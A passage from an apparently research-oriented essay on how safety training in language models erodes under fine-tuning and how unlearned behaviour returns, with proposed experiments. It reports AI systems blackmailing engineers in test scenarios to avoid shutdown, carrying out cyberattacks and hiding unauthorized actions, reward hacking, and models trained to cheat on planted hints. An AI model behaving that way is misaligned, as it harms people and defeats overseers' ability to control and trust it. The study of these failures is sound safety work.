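General abilities declined less than safety, as Guo and colleagues emphasise, but the losses were not always small. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 69% to 55% in the standard Llama model and from 74% to 70% in Qwen. Part of Llama's loss of safety may therefore reflect general damage.

To investigate the loss of refusals, the researchers decoded each layer's activity as if it came from the last layer, then compared the scores for words that begin a refusal with those for words that begin a compliant answer. In the original model, refusal words scored higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, their scores still rose from layer to layer, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and stayed higher.

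They then copied activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, while both processed the same request. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, but the researchers copied activity at only one position in the text, so later layers could still draw on altered activity at other positions.

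The last layers also stood out when Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals were to changes in the weights. Safety training had made refusals far less sensitive throughout most of the network. After harmless fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the sensitivity of answers to science questions rose 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the route to refusal had become fragile. However, their measure depends on gradients, which are small when a model predicts refusals confidently and grow when it no longer does. The increase may therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

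Ten safety examples were enough to restore the refusals after brief training on harmless data, and 50 were enough after much longer training. Even without new training, starting the model's reply with an apology reduced harmful answers from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama and from 60% to 2% in another. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had kept its internal representations of safety.

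This doesn't show savings, because a model that never had safety training might also learn to refuse from a few examples. It might also follow an apology with a refusal, since such text usually continues that way. The experiments by Huang and colleagues are better evidence because they compare models that currently behave the same but had different amounts of earlier safety training.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

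Several of these explanations could be true at once. The sensitive directions in the curvature account may lie mostly in the last layers, and the rebound formula doesn't specify which weights change. But the explanations suggest different experiments.

To separate elasticity from the rebound formula, researchers could pretrain small models on text in which refusing harmful requests is normal, then train them to comply. Elasticity predicts that further training on unrelated text would bring the refusals back. Under the simplified rebound formula, the result depends on whether the model's refusals or its compliant answers are more varied. The experiment on emergent misalignment can't distinguish the two explanations, since training on good advice would return a model to normal under either one.

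Testing the curvature account requires a record of the weights during training. If movement along the sensitive directions starts near zero and grows with the square of time, curvature is probably causing it. If the movement grows steadily from the first update, training on the new task is directly moving the weights along those directions. A sudden rise in harmful answers can't distinguish the two cases, because a model can switch abruptly from refusing to complying even when the underlying internal changes are smooth.

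The best test of the routing account would change the model's weights rather than its activity. Researchers could restore only the last layers of a fine-tuned model to their earlier values, or keep those layers fixed during training on harmless data. If the damage is confined to the last layers, the model should still refuse harmful requests. If it stops refusing, earlier layers must be passing on a changed signal.

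Training longer on harmless data would be another test. If refusals return quickly only because their representations are intact, restoration should slow once gradual drift has erased those representations, as it did for the deleted rules in Luo and colleagues' grammar models.

### Breadth of alignment training

Safety training can also fail without any later fine-tuning, when a model faces a situation the training did not cover. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior mainly to gaps in safety training. At the time, Claude's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while the scenarios required it to act on its own. They suggest that Claude fell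 back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced misaligned choices only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI's actions were acceptable in both sets, so the explanations seem to have mattered.

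Training on quite different examples, in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well with 3 million tokens as training on scenarios like the test did with 85 million. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit, which suggests that it had learned something more general. The quality of the answers mattered too. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

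Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. More varied training also helped. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations improved behaviour in the test scenarios, even though the model didn't need the tools.

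The benefit of the documents lasted through later *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. But these rewards were for harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects of broad training would last through later training on unrelated or opposing data. Huang and colleagues' comparison of narrow and varied refusals comes closer to testing this, but it concerns refusals rather than ethical reasoning.

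Broad training also seems to have limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the misalignment that can follow from *reward hacking* (earning rewards in ways the developers did not intend). Kutasov and colleagues had not claimed that their methods would prevent reward hacking.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internals to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

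## Predictions for fine-tuned models and experiments to test them

Researchers have measured relearning in language models by counting updates or tokens of text, and by tracking log-odds or the share of answers that return. These results are hard to compare with each other, and even harder to compare with results from people. A common measure makes it easier to say what the motor experiments predict for fine-tuned models and which results would contradict those predictions.

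### The savings index

Take two models that currently behave alike, although only one of them learned the material before and then lost it. Let $C_{\text{exposed}}$ be the relearning cost of that model and $C_{\text{never}}$ the cost for the never-exposed model. The *savings index* is

$$I=\frac{C_{\text{never}}-C_{\text{exposed}}}{C_{\text{never}}}$$

If the unexposed model needs 100 updates and the exposed model needs 82, the index is 18%. If the exposed model needs 120, the index is −20%, which is anti-savings. The same formula measures anterograde interference if both models learn the opposite behaviour instead. A negative index then means that the earlier training slowed the new learning.

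Several earlier results can be expressed on this scale. The speech models of Plantinga and colleagues relearned a lost language with an index of 14%. For invented facts, Zhou found 24% after 50 steps of other training, about 18% after 100 and 21% after 150. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, comparing 50 steps or fewer with 350 gives an index of at least 86%, for a much broader capability. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related measure of resistance to relearning for image models, and reports that the measure's sensitivity depends on the size of the training steps.

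The index also depends on the level at which a behaviour counts as relearned. If earlier training saves 18 updates at the start and none after that, the index is 18% for a level that takes 100 updates to reach and 6% for one that takes 300. In Zhou's experiment, the advantage peaked after about two updates and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth. Experimenters should therefore fix the level in advance and show the whole relearning curve.

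Some models won't reach the target level within the training budget. For these models, Song and colleagues record the budget as a lower limit on the training needed. Leaving them out would make relearning look faster than it is.

### Controls

The two models should behave alike when relearning starts. Huang and colleagues found suitable starting points by testing their models every 128 updates during the reversal, then checking every update around the point where the score returned to its original level. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) instead describes saving the model after every pass through the data, retraining every saved version, and comparing those that started with nearly the same accuracy.

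The models being compared should match in the probability they give the old behaviour as well as in their answers, because a behaviour that has disappeared from a model's output can still become less probable, as the deleted rules did in the experiments of Luo and colleagues. The threshold for a match needs to be chosen carefully. Zhou planned to treat two models as equivalent if a measure of the distance between their answer probabilities was below 0.03. But even models with the same history were 0.040 apart if they differed in their *seed*, the number that sets the random choices in training, so models with different histories could not reasonably have been expected to meet that threshold.

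The never-exposed model has to go through the same suppression as the exposed one, because ordinary practice can slow later learning, as Avraham and Ivry found in people. Suppression should also move both models' weights the same distance, usually measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in all the weights. An experimenter can save many versions of each model during suppression and look for pairs that match in both behaviour and distance.

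Relearning should start with a fresh optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates. Adam, for example, keeps running averages of recent gradients. If the averages from suppression carried over, the first relearning updates would partly continue the suppression. Luo and colleagues reset the averages, and Zhou created a new optimiser for every fact. The best learning rate may differ between models, so experimenters should try several rates, as Lee and colleagues did.

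Every condition needs several seeds. Even Zhou's three runs say little about how much the result varies from one training run to another.

Finally, the material should be harmless, such as invented facts, an additional language or a kind of arithmetic. Researchers can then build a model that has certainly never seen the material, which is much harder to do with hazardous knowledge.

### The rival explanation

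Fast relearning might be explained without comparing it to motor memory. The *small-change explanation* is that suppression may barely change the weights, so relearning has little to reverse. The *pretraining explanation* is that fine-tuned models are pulled back towards their pretrained behaviour, an effect that Ji and colleagues proposed and called elasticity.

Some evidence supports the first idea. Siddiqui and colleagues reported in 2025 that unlearned models resisted relearning better if their weights had moved further from the original model's. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing methods for removing toxic language.

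However, *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak relationship between distance and the return of forgotten text. The correlation across 30 unlearned models was −0.36, and it shrank to −0.10 without the models made by the paper's own method. Distance also can't explain why the score for reproducing forgotten text rose about three times as much after RMU as after NPO, since the two methods moved the weights almost equally far. In a model with a billion weights, NPO moved them by 0.75 and RMU by 0.77. After identical retraining on forgotten and retained facts, the score rose by 0.21 in the NPO model and by 0.64 in the RMU model. In a model three times as large, the distances were 1.51 and 1.49, and the increases were 0.20 and 0.70.

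Chen and colleagues propose that it matters which weights move. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they measure the average activity of the unit that feeds it, both on the material to forget, $x_j^f$, and on the material to retain, $x_j^r$. They then calculate how important the weight is for each:

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

If $D$ holds the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, their score is

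$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

The score is high if unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forgotten material and left the others alone. Higher scores went with less relearning (the correlation was −0.78, or −0.74 without the paper's own method). But the score mainly separates methods that change a selected set of weights from methods that change nearly all of them a little. It doesn't explain the difference between NPO and RMU, since RMU has a slightly higher score but showed far more relearning.

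The pretraining explanation is also incomplete, since it can't by itself explain the remnant of earlier training that Huang and colleagues found in models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level. Either explanation could still be right, so an experiment on savings is more useful if the two predict different results.

### Savings for refusals as well as facts

Smith and colleagues found that after people learn two opposite force fields, spontaneous recovery favours whichever they learned first. If savings in models depend as little on what was learned, a model should quickly regain both lost refusals and lost capabilities.

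Questions about an invented city would make a harmless test. One group of models first learns to decline them, while another learns to answer them with invented facts. The first group then learns to answer with guesses and the second to decline, until both return to their starting level. Finally, each group relearns the behaviour it was taught first. Models that were never exposed to the first stage go through only the second and third.

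Both groups should have a positive index. The prediction fails if the index is clearly positive for the facts but close to zero for declining. The pretraining explanation predicts no savings in either group, because the models learned neither behaviour in pretraining. The small-change explanation predicts savings in both, so this experiment can't count against it.

Huang and colleagues came close to running this test. They found that both safe and misaligned behaviour returned faster the longer the earlier training had lasted, from 128 to 1,024 updates. But they didn't put a never-exposed model through the same reversal, so an index can't be calculated for either behaviour. Still, this prediction has the best support of the six and is unlikely to fail altogether.

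### Longer first training and longer suppression

In Sing and Smith's experiment, interference grew with longer practice and then levelled off. Under the two-process model, a long washout should erase the memory, but Hadjiosif and colleagues still found savings after 800 normal reaches. In fine-tuned models, longer initial training should increase both savings and interference, while very long suppression should reduce the savings and may turn them into anti-savings.

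A suitable experiment would compare five amounts of initial training: none, just enough to learn the material, and two, four and eight times that much. With three seeds each, this takes 15 suppression runs. The experimenter would save each model after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 suppression updates, then retrain all 60 saved versions. At a learning rate of 0.0001, these lengths should cover both the fast suppression and the slow drift that Luo and colleagues describe.

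Testing for interference requires no extra runs, because suppressing a behaviour means training the model on the opposite one. A model with more first training starts suppression further from the opposite behaviour, so the experimenter should count training only from the point where the model's behaviour has returned to its level before the first training, as Sing and Smith did with people.

The prediction is wrong if the index doesn't rise with the length of first training, or if it is as high after 100,000 updates of suppression as after 100. Varying the length of first training also helps distinguish the explanations. Under the small-change explanation, only the distance the weights move during suppression matters, so models matched on that distance should relearn equally fast, however long they first trained. The pretraining explanation doesn't predict a lasting effect of first training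 either. Varying the length of suppression is less informative because longer suppression also moves the weights further, so savings should shrink under the small-change explanation too.

Long suppression makes the old behaviour ever less probable and also lets the weights drift, and this design would not separate the two effects. Limiting the depth of suppression, as Luo and colleagues did, could separate them, though they did not test how fast those models relearned. If savings still disappear on the usual schedule under this limit, drift is responsible. If savings last much longer, the depth of suppression was the main obstacle to relearning.

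Existing results support the prediction about savings more than the one about interference. Huang and colleagues found that longer initial training sped up relearning. Luo and colleagues found that longer suppression removed most of the savings in their bilingual models, and that their grammar models relearned some rules more slowly than a network with random weights learned them. But nobody has yet shown anti-savings after long suppression by comparing the suppressed model with a proper control that was never exposed to the material.

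Longer safety training, however, did not slow the reversal in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues found that it sped up the reversal. If that holds when models start from equal behaviour, this half of the prediction is wrong for safety training. Invented facts may be different, since Zhou's experiment showed a hint of interference from competing answers, with an index of about −5%.

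### Opposite, unrelated and no further training

How well people relearn depends on what they do after first learning. Avraham and Ivry found that implicit adaptation was weaker the second time after washout with a visible cursor, but not after washout without one. Kitago and colleagues found that people who sat idle retained more of what they had learned than people who kept moving. Models that learn the same amount at first should therefore need different amounts of training to relearn it, depending on the training that follows the first learning.

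The comparison needs an extra step in models, because a model that receives no training after learning a behaviour still shows it and has nothing to relearn. The experimenter should first suppress the behaviour in all models and then make three copies of each. The first copy trains on opposite targets, such as wrong answers to the same questions, for another 5,000 updates. The second trains on unrelated text for the same number of updates, and the third doesn't train at all. The never-exposed models go through the same three conditions.

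The numbers in this table are invented to show what a result in line with the prediction could look like.

| Further training | Updates, never-exposed model | Updates, exposed model | Savings index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 82 | 18% |
| Unrelated text | 110 | 94 | 15% |
| Opposite targets | 140 | 133 | 5% |

Each condition needs its own never-exposed model because further training can slow all later learning. Suppose opposite training instead raised the number of updates needed to 140 for the never-exposed model and 115 for the model relearning the behaviour. Relearning would take 40% longer than without opposite training, but the index would still be 18%. Opposite training would then have interfered with learning in general without damaging what remained of the old behaviour.

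The prediction would be wrong if recovery took the same amount of training in all three conditions. If the small-change explanation is right, any difference is due to distance, so the first two copies should need equal training when the experimenter compares versions that have moved equally far. If the pretraining explanation is right, the result should depend on the unrelated text. Text that resembles the pretraining data should make it easier to recover a capability learned in pretraining and harder to recover a behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

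No existing study has all three conditions. Zhou compared right answers, competing answers and no answers, but as the model's first training on a fact rather than after it had learned and lost the fact. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level of their grammar with new ones instead of only deleting some. The models first fell back on the structure below the changed level, then slowly relearned the levels above it. Retraining those models on the original grammar, alongside models whose grammar had only lost rules, would directly test whether opposite training does more damage than disuse.

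### Recovery during unrelated training

In spontaneous recovery, a cancelled adaptation returns while a person makes error-free reaches. A test for this effect in a language model has to use unrelated training in place of those reaches.

In this test, a model learns a set of invented facts thoroughly, then trains on wrong answers just until the right ones are as improbable as they were at the start. It then trains on unrelated text while the experimenter tracks the probability of the right answers without showing them again. This probability should rise for a while, and it should rise less if the model trained longer on the wrong answers. The prediction is wrong if the probability never rises further than it does in a model that never saw the facts but otherwise went through the same stages.

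He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given a certain wrong answer. They then measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but changed to the hinted wrong answer when given one. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this share was 70.3% after training to cheat and 5.9% after training on correct reasoning. Further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised it to 11.1%. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share went only from 3.9% to 4.5% at this last stage, which is within the variation between runs.

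The larger model may have been returning to the cheating it had learned, or just to its original behaviour, as the pretraining explanation predicts. GPT-OSS-20B already followed the hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat. He and colleagues also trained models on insecure computer code, which made them give harmful answers to ordinary questions. After suppression, unrelated reasoning examples hardly changed this behaviour. Testing with invented facts would avoid the ambiguity because the original model never learned them, so a return to pretrained behaviour would leave accuracy on them at chance.

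Chen and colleagues provide more evidence, though their retraining data was partly related to the forgotten facts. Their models unlearned facts about some fictitious authors and then trained only on facts about others. In a model unlearned by gradient ascent, the score for reproducing the forgotten text rose from 0.086 to 0.284, while it stayed at about 0.064 in a model never exposed to that text. Some of this rise may reflect a general recovery, because unlearning had badly damaged the first model's overall performance and retraining repaired it. In a less damaged model, unlearned with NPO, the score rose from 0.126 to 0.215.

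Their theory also helps predict which unrelated training will have an effect. An update changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input unit, so training can't undo a change to a weight whose input unit stays inactive throughout. If this is right, recovery should depend on how much the unrelated text activates the same units as the forgotten material, even if the two share no topic.

The small-change explanation also predicts some recovery, since almost any disturbance could undo a slight suppression. A good control would be to add random noise to the weights of a suppressed model, moving them as far as the unrelated training did. If the noise restores the behaviour just as well, the suppression was fragile, and we don't need a slower memory to explain the recovery.

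### Cues from the original training context

Morehead and colleagues found that seeing a red cursor was enough to make people aim to the side before they had made an error, as the contextual model of Heald and colleagues would predict. A reminder of the original training context should have a similar effect in a fine-tuned model.

With invented facts, the experimenter can easily control the context in which the model learns them. During first training, every document begins with the same line, for example "From the harbour bulletin". The experimenter then suppresses the facts using the same questions without that line, and retrains copies of the suppressed model with the harbour line, with a different line or with none. The model should have seen the different line just as often, but in front of other material. If context matters, the facts should be more probable with the harbour line than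 with the different line even before retraining, and the model should need fewer updates to relearn them. The prediction fails if both lines work equally well.

In this experiment, a difference between the two lines would be particularly hard to reconcile with the rival explanation. All the copies start with identical weights, so neither their pretraining nor their distance from the original model can explain the difference.

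However, suppression never used the harbour line, so the model may simply have learned to give wrong answers only when the line is absent. To test this simpler explanation, a second group of models should go through suppression with the line present. In the contextual model, suppression would then mostly overwrite the old memory if the learner takes the line as proof of the old context. If the learner infers a new context despite the line, it would store the wrong answers separately and keep more of the old memory.

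*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising certain key words in a question made models give answers they had supposedly unlearned, without any retraining. The method recovered about twice as much as one that sampled answers at random. The key words came from the question itself, so the result shows that wording matters but doesn't show whether the original training context does.

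A test by Luo and colleagues seems to contradict the prediction, but the cue they gave the fine-tuned model wasn't useful. The cue was the first half of a sequence from the full grammar, in which about half of the rules were deleted ones. The model wrote the second half using almost only the kept rules. In the original grammar, each rule was chosen independently at random, so a deleted rule in the first half had never made another deleted rule more likely in the second. If the deleted rules had always appeared together during pretraining, the test would have been much closer to the experiments on people.

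### Elicitation just before unlearning

Hardwicke and colleagues could not reproduce the best-known evidence for reconsolidation in motor learning, and in more recent experiments, recalling an adaptation protected it. Getting a model to use a capability just before unlearning should therefore not make the unlearning last longer.

Eliciting a capability through ordinary prompting can't affect later unlearning, because answering questions doesn't change a model's weights. The prediction that elicitation makes no difference is therefore testable only if the elicitation involves training, such as a few updates on the capability itself. The experiment then needs the same four groups as a reconsolidation study: elicitation and unlearning, elicitation alone, unlearning alone, and neither. All groups should receive the same number of updates, with neutral text in place of whatever a group leaves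 out.

The experimenter should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, for example 5% of the training needed to relearn. The prediction then holds if the whole uncertainty interval for the difference lies within 5% in either direction, and it fails if elicitation clearly increases the training needed by more than 5%. The rival explanation also predicts no benefit once the distances are equal. Finding a benefit would therefore be more informative than finding none, because none of the explanations predicts one.

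The closest existing experiment found greater durability, but for a different procedure. He et al. collected misaligned answers and cut them off partway. During reinforcement learning, the model had to continue from these openings as well as from ordinary prompts, and it received rewards for returning to good behaviour. When they later gave GPT-OSS-20B 2,000 new examples of cheating, the cheating rate rose to 21.8% with this method, called PEARL, and to 36.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For the harmful answers caused by insecure code, PEARL kept misalignment below 2% after 18,000 examples, compared with 14.8% after supervised training. Here, PEARL's effect also lasted longer than that of ordinary reinforcement learning with an equal number of sampled answers.

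This doesn't contradict the prediction, because PEARL not only elicits the behaviour beforehand but also gives a model practice in abandoning a bad answer it has begun. Misbehaving openings alone seem to do little. When He and colleagues used similar openings in supervised training, the cheating rate after the 2,000 examples was 35.4%, against 35.5% without them. PEARL doesn't help every model more, however, since Qwen3-4B resisted the 2,000 examples better after ordinary supervised training.

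A variation on their method would test the effect of timing. One model would get all the misbehaving openings in a block before suppression, and another would get the same openings spread throughout suppression. If suppression becomes more durable only in the second model, the benefit comes from practice in recovering rather than from elicitation beforehand.

### Differences between people and trained networks

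Because a model's weights change only during training, none of the six predictions is about the effect of waiting. People's memories can fade or consolidate during rest, so the copies that receive no further training are not equivalent to resting people. An experimenter could mix some old material into later training as a substitute for overnight consolidation, but that would give the model extra practice, which sleeping people don't get.

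The role of conscious strategy is a more serious problem. *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects* reports that people aimed better on the second encounter while their implicit learning got weaker. If a fine-tuned model's weight updates are more like implicit learning, the human evidence predicts anti-savings, and the expectation of a positive index would rest mainly on simulated networks. If they are more like remembering a strategy, the prediction is savings, but a model has no obvious equivalent of deciding to aim to the left. The nearest thing may be reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Experimenters should run the tests with and without such reasoning, because a model might use it to work out an old answer that it no longer gives directly.

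The same savings index could have different causes. In the simplest motor model, people show savings because they retain more from one movement to the next or because they learn more from each error. A network trained without weight decay doesn't lose anything between updates, and the experimenter sets its learning rate. Any savings must therefore come from its starting weights, which may put it closer to the old behaviour or make each update more effective. An experimenter can distinguish these two explanations by starting the exposed and never-exposed models at the same probability of the old behaviour and comparing how much each gains from a single update.

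Training lengths don't translate either. A reach gives a person one error to learn from, while an update can average over hundreds of examples. Forty reaches might correspond to four updates or 4,000, so the motor experiments can predict only the direction of an effect and the ranking of the conditions. A person can meet a perturbation for the second time only once, but an experimenter can copy a model and test how it relearns with and without a cue, or after three different kinds of further training.
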